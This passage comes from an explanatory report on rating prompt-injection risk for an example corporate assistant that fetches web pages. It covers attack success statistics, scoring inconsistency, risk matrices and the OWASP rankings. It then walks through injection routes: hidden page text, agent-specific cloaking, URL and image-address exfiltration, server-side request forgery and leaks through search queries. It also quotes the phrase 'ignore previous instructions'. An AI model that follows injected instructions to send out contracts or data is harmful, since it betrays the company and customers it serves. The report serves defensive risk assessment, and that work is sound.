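Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same flattening. In the graphical interface, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% after about 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed that level at the eighth.

The formula underestimates the chance of success when attackers learn from earlier attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who has found a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 therefore has roughly an even chance or better of succeeding with it again, rather than a 0.5% chance. Attackers can also develop an attack on one model and use it on another. The 44 rerun attacks that had originally succeeded against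 Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models tested. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

David C hopes that monitoring failed tool calls will reveal an attacker's early attempts, but an attacker who practises on another copy of the model may send the company only the attack that works. One hostile page can also produce many attempts. If five account managers ask about the same supplier, and their assistants all fetch a page whose attack works half the time, the chance that at least one assistant follows it is about 97%, assuming the attempts are independent.

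### When no attack succeeds

Some tests end without a single success, and it is tempting to record the likelihood as zero. The same formula, turned round, shows what such a result allows. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With independent attempts, a true rate above 3/n would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

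| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate consistent with the result | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 720 | 0.42% | 34% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The row for 200 attempts matches a result VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. The row for 720 matches the Trajectory Labs test of Anthropic's automated approval check. Both results are good, but neither rules out a rate that would worry a company facing a persistent attacker. The last column gives the worst case consistent with the data, not the expected case.

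Attempts provide less evidence about the success rate when their outcomes are correlated. If testers take ten basic attacks and reword each of them 20 times, they have 200 attempts. But if all 20 versions of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to ten independent trials, and the highest success rate consistent with ten failures is about 26%. A test report should therefore state how many distinct attacks the testers tried and how many times they ran them. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers, which no number of attempts can establish.

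### Injection results in recent system cards

Model developers now publish injection rates with many of their releases. The figures below come from three cards published in 2026. The Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rates come from a summary of the June card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), and the GPT rates come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Card published | Test | Attack success rate |
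|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
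| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | OpenAI's internal test | 3.77% per query |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's internal test | 0.21% per query |

The trend is clearly downwards. Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But the rows can't be ranked against each other, because their rates don't all measure the same thing. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% equals Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the competition, yet Gemini's is a rate per attempt, which would come to about 74% over 15 independent attempts, while GPT-6 Astra's already covers all 15. A reviewer who quotes 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 should be just as careful. If it is a rate for independent single attempts, the chance of at least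 one success within 200 is 56%. If it is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the chance is 0.41%.

The GPT-6 Astra figures may also make the model look more resistant than it is. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from competitions held in the first months of 2026, before the model's release in September, so nobody had adapted them to it. Nasr and colleagues showed how much attack success rates can rise when attackers adapt to their target. OpenAI's internal test uses an automated attacker, but it comes from the same GPT-Red programme that OpenAI uses to train the model to resist injection, so a good result is weaker evidence than it would be against an unfamiliar attacker.

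### What a rate leaves out

The largest omission is how often anyone will attack. For the example assistant, the expected number of successful injections through web pages in a year is roughly:

pages fetched × share of pages carrying a relevant attack × chance that an attack works

Suppose 200 account managers each cause the assistant to fetch 1,000 pages a year, and an attack works 2% of the time, the rate measured in testing. If one page in 100,000 carries an attack aimed at assistants of this kind, the company should expect two attempts and 0.04 successes a year, or one success every 25 years. If one page in 1,000 does, it should expect 200 attempts and, at the same 2% rate, four successes a year. The company can count its page fetches from the tool platform's log, but it has to observe the live web to estimate the share of hostile pages, because a red-team exercise can't measure it.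 Even then, the average would not account for an attacker who targeted this company by planting pages where its staff were likely to look.

The test also has to resemble the deployment. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (May 2026), a test platform for agents, reports that indirect attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 9.5% of the time in Anthropic's own agent software and 12.5% in OpenClaw, apparently on legal tasks. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 66.2% and 65.0% in two kinds of agent software. The choice of software therefore made little difference there. The task and interface seem to matter much more. In Anthropic's tests, the rate for the same Claude model ranged from 0% in a coding environment to 17.8% per attempt in a graphical interface. A reviewer of the example assistant should be especially wary of coding results, because in the 2026 competition coding agents had the lowest overall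 rate (2.5%) and agents that call tools, as the example assistant does, had the highest (4.8%).

A combined success rate for all kinds of harm can also hide a high rate for the one that matters. In the legal tests, redirecting an email to the wrong recipient was among the most effective attacks, succeeding up to 88.2% of the time. This attack closely resembles stealing contracts through the example assistant. Biased profiling succeeded less often, so averaging the two would understate the risk to the contracts.

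A low attack success rate can even result from a model's limited capability. The open model OSS-120B had a rate of 30.9% in the same tests, less than half of GPT-5.2's, although its safety training was weaker. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* attributes this to the model's limited context, which made it miss the injected text. A company that gave the model a longer context might therefore raise the attack success rate without changing any obvious security setting.

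Attack rates don't measure accidents, such as sending one customer's prices to another, which developers measure separately. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and data left the organisation improperly in 4.3% of tests. Giving the model written rules on when to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but the rate of improper data transfers stayed about the same, at 4.5%. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use, but they suggest that the example company shouldn't rely on the assistant to ask before sending a risky email.

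Finally, a measured attack rate applies only to the model version tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the 5.2 card, lists a new section on prompt injection. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A company running either of the November models should use that model's own results, not the June or September figures.

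Newer model versions usually resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 would have raised the attack rate measured in the competition from 0.5% to 1.3%. Settings also affect the rate. On Kimi K2, 30% of the collected attacks worked when the model reasoned before acting, and 35% when it did not. Most models in the competition ran with this reasoning off, while many companies leave it on.

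### Setting a level and comparing options

Justifying a high rating takes much less testing than justifying a low one. If testers succeed three times in 20 attempts on the company's own assistant, the true rate for attacks like theirs could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, assuming the attempts are independent. Even 3% is serious for an agent that an attacker can approach many times, so the team can rate the injection step High immediately. To rate it Low, the team needs several hundred distinct attempts by people who know the defences and revise their attacks, on the exact model, tools and settings that employees will use. The testers must also count the harm that the company cares about.

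Even a test of that quality supports only an estimate of how likely each attempt is to succeed, which MATRA calls residual success likelihood. It doesn't show how many attempts to expect. If the company can't estimate that number, it is more honest to report "about 2% per attempt, attempts unknown" than to convert the rate to an annual probability.

A test can have more faults and still support a comparison, because many of those faults affect both sides equally. Suppose the company runs the same 300 attacks on the example assistant with and without a filter, and 30 succeed without it and 12 with it. The filter has cut the rate from 10% to 4%, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 2 to 10 percentage points if the attacks are independent. The company can reasonably prefer the configuration with the filter, even though neither percentage predicts what will happen in practice.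 The two tests must differ in only one respect. In October, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presented an adaptive "isolated-variable" method based on the same idea, from a study of 14 models.

Measured attack rates are fairly reliable for comparing models. The ranking in the 2026 competition stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and its broad pattern remained when the organisers reran the successful attacks. Attack rates are less reliable for comparing defences, because one defence may happen to block the particular attacks in the test. Before the company chooses a defence, the testers should revise their attacks against each one separately, with the same time and budget for each.

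The example assistant has not been tested this way. If it ran on GPT-6 Astra, the September figures could justify a Moderate rating for the injection step, but not a Low one, because they come from other tools and from attacks not adapted to the model. A firm block on outside email needs a different test. The team should try every way of addressing a message, including aliases, forwarding rules and mailing lists with outside members, and treat the block as broken if even one message gets out.

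## Whether ratings are consistent and match real incidents

All four ways of rating risk leave something to the reviewer's judgement, even if only which test results to trust. A manager has good reason to act on a rating if a second competent reviewer would reach the same one, and if the risks rated high tend to be the ones that later cause harm. Agreement alone isn't enough, because reviewers who share a mistaken belief will also agree.

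### How far CVSS scorers agree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four security problems each using version 3.1. The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. The study concentrated on three questions that experienced scorers had said cause arguments: where the attacker has to be, whether a user has to do something, and whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component (called Scope in version 3.1).

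On Scope, the participants split roughly 60 to 40 for each of the five vulnerabilities examined. The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the answers ÷ variance if everyone answered at random)

For a question with two answers, coded 0 and 1, random answering gives a variance of 0.25. A 60/40 split gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the agreement coefficient is about 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The answer on Scope can change the severity band. One of the vulnerabilities, a flaw in Google Chrome, scores 8.8 (High) with the official answer and 9.6 (Critical) with the other answer and everything else unchanged.

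Participants also disagreed about user interaction. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page, and the code runs when somebody visits the page. CVSS's published examples count the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of the participants did. Version 4.0 replaced Scope with ratings for subsequent systems and divided user interaction into active and passive, but both ratings were still open to dispute in the example assistant's injection finding.

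Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original items again, mixed with two new ones. Of these people, 68% changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards, so the scorers had not simply become stricter. The changes also seem to have been spread across the group. If every rating had the same 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one of their two, as observed.

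The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues chose difficult questions and gave scorers only short descriptions. But they also cite an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of the severity ratings differed from those in the National Vulnerability Database, even though most of the vulnerabilities were selected at random.

Years of using CVSS had no measurable effect on how often people chose the official answers, but people who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read the documents. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector just to get a Low score. This is a good reason to record the explanation for each answer as well as the answer.

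These results concern ordinary software, but I see little reason to expect closer agreement on the ten extra factors in AIVSS, which are newer and harder to define. If one reviewer of the example assistant rated four factors half a point higher than another reviewer did, their overall scores would differ by about 0.5, which is enough to move the finding from High to Critical.

### When a risk matrix reverses the order

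Reviewers who agree on likelihood and impact can still rank risks incorrectly when they combine the two. Suppose the example company uses MATRA's final table and measures likelihood as a yearly probability. It rates a probability below 10% as Low and one above 50% as High, and sets the boundaries between impact levels at $10,000 and $100,000. The figures below are invented.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
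|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends a customer the wrong prices | 60% | $15,000 | $9,000 | High × Moderate = 6 |
| An injected instruction sends a false order to a supplier | 45% | $90,000 | $40,500 | Moderate × Moderate = 4 |
| A stranger steals customer contracts | 9% | $5,000,000 | $450,000 | Low × High = 3 |

The ratings rank the three risks in reverse order of expected loss. The risk with the largest expected loss is rated half as high as the risk with the smallest, even though its expected loss is 50 times greater. This happens because the table treats a $5 million loss the same as a $101,000 loss.

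Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that rating errors are inherent in risk matrices. A matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk, and it can do worse than random choice when likelihood tends to fall as impact rises. Agents may well produce this pattern, with frequent small mistakes and rare thefts. Cox also found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

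*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the levels with numerical ranges and probability distributions. For agents, those ranges are wide because the number of attacks is unknown. If the yearly chance of contract theft could be anything from 0.1% to 9%, the expected loss runs from $5,000 to $450,000, so the theft could be the smallest of the three risks or the largest. A manager can see from the range that the order of the risks is uncertain, but can't see this from a rating of 3.

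Van hamme and colleagues' defence of coarse levels still has some merit, because their published tables made it possible to question their ratings. Most of the CVSS scorers likewise thought CVSS useful despite its inconsistency, and one liked the questions but not the scoring. Levels help people find where they disagree, but they are much less reliable for ranking two risks a cell or two apart.

A team can reduce the error by making each level cover a tenfold range and adding the level numbers instead of multiplying them. For example, chances of 1–10% and 10–100% could be levels 1 and 2, and losses of $10,000–$100,000, $100,000–$1 million and $1 million–$10 million could be levels 1, 2 and 3. The contract theft then scores 4 and the other two risks score 3. A risk that scores one point lower than another can still be up to ten times larger, but one that scores two points lower can't be larger.

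### Four assessments of OpenClaw

OpenClaw allows a rough comparison for agents, because four groups assessed it between February and May 2026. Its maintainers publish a *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*. Huang's *OpenClaw Threat Model* (2026), written for the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, assesses OpenClaw's code. MITRE (2026), the US non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated four reported cases. The fourth assessment is MATRA's.

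| Assessor | What the assessor rates | Indirect injection | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's maintainers | Threats to the platform, by likelihood and impact | High (High likelihood, High impact) | High for unauthorised commands and for data theft through web requests |
| MATRA | Complete scenarios in one deployment | No separate risk rating; High likelihood as a step | Very High (9) for stolen customer records, High (6) for an accidental database change |
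| Huang | Threats in each layer of the software, by severity label | High through uploaded files; no entry for fetched web pages | Critical |
| MITRE | Techniques, by how often they recur and how mature they are | Among the common techniques | Among the common techniques |

Much of the variation arises because the groups rated different things. MATRA's 9 covers an injection, a database query and a leak in a business whose agent can query live customer records. The maintainers have to rate injection for every user, including people whose agents have very little access. Huang gives no likelihoods, so a reader can't tell whether "Critical" means probable, harmful or both.

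MATRA assumed that OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default, while the maintainers' current document describes a Docker sandbox as the default. The difference wouldn't have changed MATRA's rating of 9, but anyone comparing ratings should always check the software's version and configuration first.

Every assessor who gave ratings put injection and tool misuse near the top, but this agreement is weaker than it appears because most threats were rated that high. The maintainers rate 9 of the 13 threats in their matrix High or Critical, and Huang rates 23 of 39 that high.

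Malicious skills are a better test because two assessors rate nearly the same event. The maintainers rate the publication of a harmful skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, as Critical. Huang rates poisoning of that marketplace as Medium, but harmful code in an installed skill as Critical. The Medium rating may apply to the marketplace and the Critical rating to the user's computer, but a team that looked up only one entry could set the wrong priority.

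The maintainers' matrix also gives different ratings to threats with the same likelihood and impact. Medium likelihood and Critical impact produce a Critical risk for stolen credentials but a High risk for unauthorised commands. High likelihood and Medium impact produce a High risk for exhausted resources but a Medium risk for evading the marketplace's checks. The maintainers may have had good reasons for these choices, but the matrix doesn't record them. With a fixed table like MATRA's, they would have had to give equal inputs equal ratings or write down an exception.

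New evidence hasn't changed the ratings. In February, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026) rated the residual risk of indirect injection High, because the model might ignore the warning wrapped around outside text. The current entry, in OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, lists that risk as dependent on the model, and the neighbouring entry on direct injection cites attack rates from the 2026 competition. The likelihood in the matrix is still High. That would make sense if the matrix showed inherent risk, but it isn't labelled as inherent or residual.

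MITRE avoids severity ratings and uses the maturity of an attack as a stand-in for its likelihood. This ties the assessment to observed events, but there were only four, and only one began with an injection in a web page. Security researchers discovered or demonstrated all four, so the frequencies partly reflect what researchers chose to investigate in the two weeks before the report.

### Practitioners' votes and recorded incidents

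OWASP has compared expert opinion with a much larger set of incidents. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications, published on 3 August (OWASP, 2026), was the first edition to use incident data in the ranking. According to ReversingLabs, a security vendor that interviewed the project's co-chair Steve Wilson, the team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for the team's classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, so that one unusual year of data couldn't overturn the vote.

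The table combines the rankings with the comparison in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

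Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. In OWASP's September announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls it the risk for which expert opinion most clearly matches incidents, and concludes that companies should start by limiting what a fooled agent can reach. Zenity sells security for agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the match between opinion and incidents supports rating agents by what they can reach.

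OWASP can't have applied the weights to plain rank positions. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh on incidents, so it would average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure came second on both, so it would average 2 and rank ahead. Prompt injection still ranked higher, so the calculation must have used something else, such as the size of each vote or broad tiers. Readers need to know which method OWASP used before they treat the list as evidence about likelihood.

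The list covers models used as components of an application. OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, from December 2025, had more than 100 contributing experts and covers models that act through tools. It ranks agent goal hijacking first and tool misuse second. Both lists apply to the example assistant, but a risk's rank on either list isn't a rating for the assistant, because the rank doesn't depend on what this company's agent can open or send.

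### How reporting bias distorts the record

In its report, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but it is an argument about inherent risk. If defences stop most attacks, a well-defended company has lower residual risk, and the low count partly reflects that. The explanation is also hard to test, since the count would also be low if attackers had seldom tried.

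Reporting rules provide another explanation. OpenClaw treats an injection that doesn't get past a technical boundary as out of scope for vulnerability reports. This is reasonable for maintainers who have no code to fix, but it means that an attack that persuades the agent to misuse a permitted tool may never enter a vulnerability database. A company may also miss a theft or keep quiet about it, whereas a confidently wrong answer is visible to whoever relied on it.

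Differences in how often incidents become public can reverse the apparent order of two risks. Suppose prompt injections cause 1,000 harmful incidents in a year and 1% become public, while wrong answers cause 200 and 20% become public. A database of public incidents would contain 10 injections and 40 wrong answers, although injections caused five times as many incidents. The counts also don't show how many systems were exposed or how large each loss was, so a reviewer can't use them to estimate likelihood or impact for a single deployment.

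Misinformation still matters despite the bias. Invicti points out that a model's wrong answer can now lead directly to a wrong action in another system. The example assistant could email an outdated price even without an attacker, and a review based only on the practitioners' vote would probably give this too little attention.

Sampling the assistant's own emails would give the company better evidence on such accidents. The company could then compare the error rate with the likelihood that two reviewers had independently assigned. Attacks are harder to count this way because an injection that the model ignores leaves no unusual tool call in the log.

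## The threat model for web retrieval

In this threat model, the attacker is anyone who can put text on a public web page. They need no account on the company's systems and no contact with its staff. A company that can't count prompt injections in its own logs can still work out where they would enter and look at what strangers have already published.

The attacker doesn't have to own the page either. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched a large archive of the public web for injected prompts and sorted them by who wrote them. Site operators wrote 80.6%, and another 17.6% were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8% came from ordinary users, in places such as comments, but their prompts appeared on 81 websites, compared with 179 for operators. A reviewer who trusts a site's owner therefore can't assume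 that everything on the site is safe.

The search provider and the owners of the websites that the assistant visits can also learn confidential facts without injecting anything.

### The query and the search provider

Suppose the account manager asks whether any recent news about Norvane Foods, an invented customer, could affect its contract renewal in March. The assistant reads the contract on the shared drive, then searches the web. To make its search more precise, it may include the customer's name, the renewal month and the 12% discount in the query. If it does, the search provider receives all three details, even though nobody has attacked the assistant.

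Queries that look harmless individually can also reveal private information when combined. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which make an agent alternate between a company's private documents and the web. A second model then sees only the web queries and tries to infer private facts. In one example, the agent searches for a retailer's traffic growth in 2020 and then for something unrelated that involves the figure 15%. An observer who sees the whole sequence can guess that traffic grew by 15%.

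When the agent was a small open model, the observer recovered all or part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. A prompt warning the agent about leaks reduced this to 25.5%, apparently because the agent searched the web less often. The same prompt greatly reduced leakage in one larger model but barely reduced it in another. Training the small model only to complete more tasks raised its leakage to 51.8%.

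These rates are too high to use as a forecast for the example assistant, because Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to invite leaks and their observer saw every query in order. But the assistant has the same weakness, since it reads contracts and writes web queries in one context.

### The ranking

The search provider returns a ranked list of titles and extracts. An attacker has to get a page onto that list, which is hard for a popular subject and much easier for an obscure one. Someone targeting this company could write about a depot closure at Norvane Foods, which few other pages would mention. The title and extract enter the model's context before the assistant fetches anything, so a short instruction in either can reach the model even if the assistant never opens the page.

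Some websites already try to influence what AI systems recommend. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,521 prompts meant to improve somebody's reputation, including 542 that told models to cite a page as an authoritative source. Nearly all of those 542 were on a single website. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a phishing site that imitated a betting brand and used visible text in its footer to present itself as the only trusted source.

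A manipulated result may contain no instructions. If a well-ranked page falsely reports that Norvane Foods is insolvent, a model that perfectly separates instructions from data could still repeat the claim to the account manager.

### The fetch

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request to an address that the attacker can't reach directly. An injected instruction could make the example assistant's page-fetch tool request an address inside the company's network. A public page could also redirect the tool to such an address without any injected instruction.

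The tool's service account has no access to company systems, but that only protects systems that require a login. A test server or an old printer may accept requests from any machine that can reach it over the network. Programs on a cloud server can often request temporary credentials from a fixed private address, and a carelessly built fetch tool could copy those credentials into the model's context.

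Whether a fetch tool can reach a company's private addresses depends on where it runs. If the model's provider runs it, those addresses are normally out of range. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lists an error for private addresses. A company that runs its own fetch tool has to build an equivalent check. The tool should look up the hostname's IP address, refuse it if it is private, connect to that same IP address, and repeat the check after every redirect. Checking only the hostname isn't enough, because an attacker can point a public hostname at a private IP address.

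A website can also show the assistant a different page from the one a person sees. It can detect an agent by its network address or by how it identifies itself, and serve the injected text only to agents. Khodayari and colleagues warn that web archives would miss such pages. Unit 42 found a related trick on a live page, where a script decoded the hidden instructions after a delay, when an initial security scan might already have finished. Only a fetch tool that runs scripts would receive that text.

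An investigator who opens a suspicious page in a browser may therefore find nothing wrong with it. The tool platform's log should store the text the assistant received as well as the page's address.

### Parsing and the context

The fetch tool converts the page into text for the model, and that text can include material no human visitor would notice. Injected pages hide text by making it white on a white background, setting its size to zero, or placing it far outside the visible area. Khodayari and colleagues classified 87% of the prompts they found as invisible to users. That figure overstates how much hidden text the example assistant would read, because more than half of all the prompts were in the technical headers that accompany a page, which many fetch tools probably never pass to a model.

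The way a page is converted seems to affect how often models follow injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of these prompts and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received plain text, compared with 1.1% when they received either HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page. Plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The HTML result is less reliable because about a fifth of those runs failed, mainly on pages too long for the model. Only 3.5% of the snapshot runs failed, so snapshots look like the better choice for the example assistant if its own tests show the same pattern.

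Deleting invisible text would help too, but visible plain text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. Any text left after the conversion stays in the context, alongside the Norvane contract, until the conversation ends.

### The next action

An assistant that follows the stranger's instruction can email the contract, which is the route a reviewer will think of first. It can also send data out through a request that appears only to read a web page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a page gives the website the full address, which websites commonly log. An injected instruction can tell the assistant to fetch a page on the attacker's site and add the contract's prices to the end of the address. The attacker can then read the prices in the log, even if the page doesn't exist.

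The same theft can happen without a tool call. If the chat window loads images automatically, it can leak the prices in an image's address, as could happen with the customer records in OpenClaw's Telegram replies. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, described this flaw when OpenAI began checking image addresses before displaying the images. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it early that year. According to his Embrace The Red blog post, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from loading such images in May 2023.

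Reviewers can still miss this route because the chat window isn't a tool, so it doesn't appear in a list of tools. In the example assistant, the guards on email and page fetching would not cover it.

### Injected pages on the live web

Several groups have looked for real prompt injection attempts. Google and Khodayari et al. both searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds billions of pages a month. Unit 42 used detections from its own security products. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes examples that another security company found by searching live sites for typical phrases. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) counts malicious text in the prompts it observes.

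| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Injected prompts in about half of the October 2025 archive | 12,075 prompts on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages |
| Google | Malicious injections in successive archives | 32% more in February 2026 than in November 2025 |
| Unit 42 | Intent of the injections it detected | 28.6% sought irrelevant output, 14.2% data destruction, 9.5% approval of banned content |
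| Forcepoint | Verified examples on live sites | Ten, including fraud, data destruction and theft of API keys |
| Check Point Research | Longer malicious payloads in observed prompts | A roughly fivefold rise from March to May 2026, to nearly 1% of prompts |

Khodayari and colleagues found an injected prompt in about one page in 124,000. The company can use this as a first estimate of the share of hostile pages when predicting attempts. If its 200 account managers cause 200,000 fetches a year, and those pages resemble the ones in the archive, the assistant should encounter one or two injected pages a year. Most would be a nuisance at worst, since the most common prompt told models to return random numbers.

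Prompts that tried to steal data were far rarer. The team found only 13, on ten pages, across the archive and two additional sources, and nine of them asked for the model's system prompt. Even if all ten pages came from the archive, that would be one page in 120 million, and this company would fetch one every 600 years.

That figure suggests that in late 2025 a page picked at random was very unlikely to contain an attempt to steal data, but reviewers should not record it as the likelihood of an attack. Account managers don't choose pages at random, and an attacker who wants the example company's contracts will write about its customers, so the company has more to fear from a targeted attack than from stray pages. The archive also leaves out most social media, and the search relied on known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which a careful attacker would avoid.

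The count may also be out of date. Google likewise found few, simple attempts at data theft, but it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. The 32% rise it reported covers only three months. Check Point Research regards longer payloads as typical of attacks delivered through content, so the increase it reported also suggests that these attacks are growing. Its 1% figure is a share of prompts, though, and doesn't measure the share of web pages that are hostile.

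### Attempts, demonstrations and victims

A scan of web pages can't show whether any agent followed the injected instructions, so these figures are counts of attempts. The most elaborate attempt Unit 42 describes, reported in December 2025, was a scam advertisement with 24 injections aimed at automated advertisement reviewers. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer. It also found pages with instructions for agents to buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal, but it doesn't report that any agent paid.

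The July 2026 attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, was a demonstration by the company Manifold Security (The Hacker News, 2026). Another extension could forge a click on Claude's website and start one of nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Claude for Chrome did not check whether a person had made the click. By default the user still had to approve the task, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 on the CVSS scale. If the user had switched approvals off, the task ran silently, and Manifold rated it 9.6. The attack worked with every Claude model Manifold tried, because the fault was in the extension's code. Anthropic had not released a fix by 14 July, eight weeks after Manifold's report.

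That attacker needs a rogue extension in the victim's browser, so the case falls outside a threat model based on published pages. An earlier flaw in the same product fits the model because it let any website silently send prompts to Anthropic's extension until the company patched it earlier in 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups the July attack with three others that separate research teams published within about ten days, which shows how much of the public evidence comes from researchers.

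The lack of confirmed victims is only weak reassurance, because a victim may not notice a leak. When an agent leaks a price in a web address, the attacker can read it in a log, while the victim may see an ordinary answer. A reviewer can fairly record that live pages contain attempted attacks, that researchers have made attacks work on real products, and that losses remain unconfirmed.

### What each control protects

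| Control | Step it protects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and figures from queries | Query | Less precise searches, and descriptions that still identify a customer |
| Domain list | Fetch | Outsiders' text on permitted sites, and extracts from other sites in search results |
| Limit on which addresses the tool may fetch | Fetch and next action | Signals sent through the choice of permitted pages |
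| Refusing private addresses | Fetch | Poorly protected company systems with public addresses |
| Filtered outbound traffic | Fetch and displayed answer | Data sent to permitted destinations, including the search provider |
| Marking external content | Context | Instructions the model follows anyway, and false facts |
| Separate context for reading | Context and next action | False answers passed back to the main model |

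Filtering queries works best alongside other measures. Gurung and colleagues trained their small model to avoid revealing queries, which cut leakage from 34.0% to 6.5%. Adding a filter that removed every named entity cut it further to 1.1%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 58.1% to 52.6%. A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it, but it can add a filter. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation in outgoing searches and page requests. If it finds any, it either blocks the request or shows the user what would be sent, so the protection depends partly on the user paying attention.

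A list of allowed domains suits an agent that needs only a few known sources. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular websites, though job boards and shopping sites had elevated rates even when they ranked near the top. Account managers research customers of every size, so a list short enough to trust would block much of their work.

#### Limits on addresses

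The example assistant's limit is based on a rule in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* that the model can't construct addresses itself. Anthropic still warns of a residual risk of data theft and suggests capping the number of requests, restricting domains or turning the tool off. Willison (2025) points out that the tool accepts addresses found in the results of a company's own tools. The example assistant's document search is one of those tools, so a supplier's file could add the attacker's addresses to the permitted set. The stricter limit proposed for the example assistant prevents this by allowing only addresses from its own web search.

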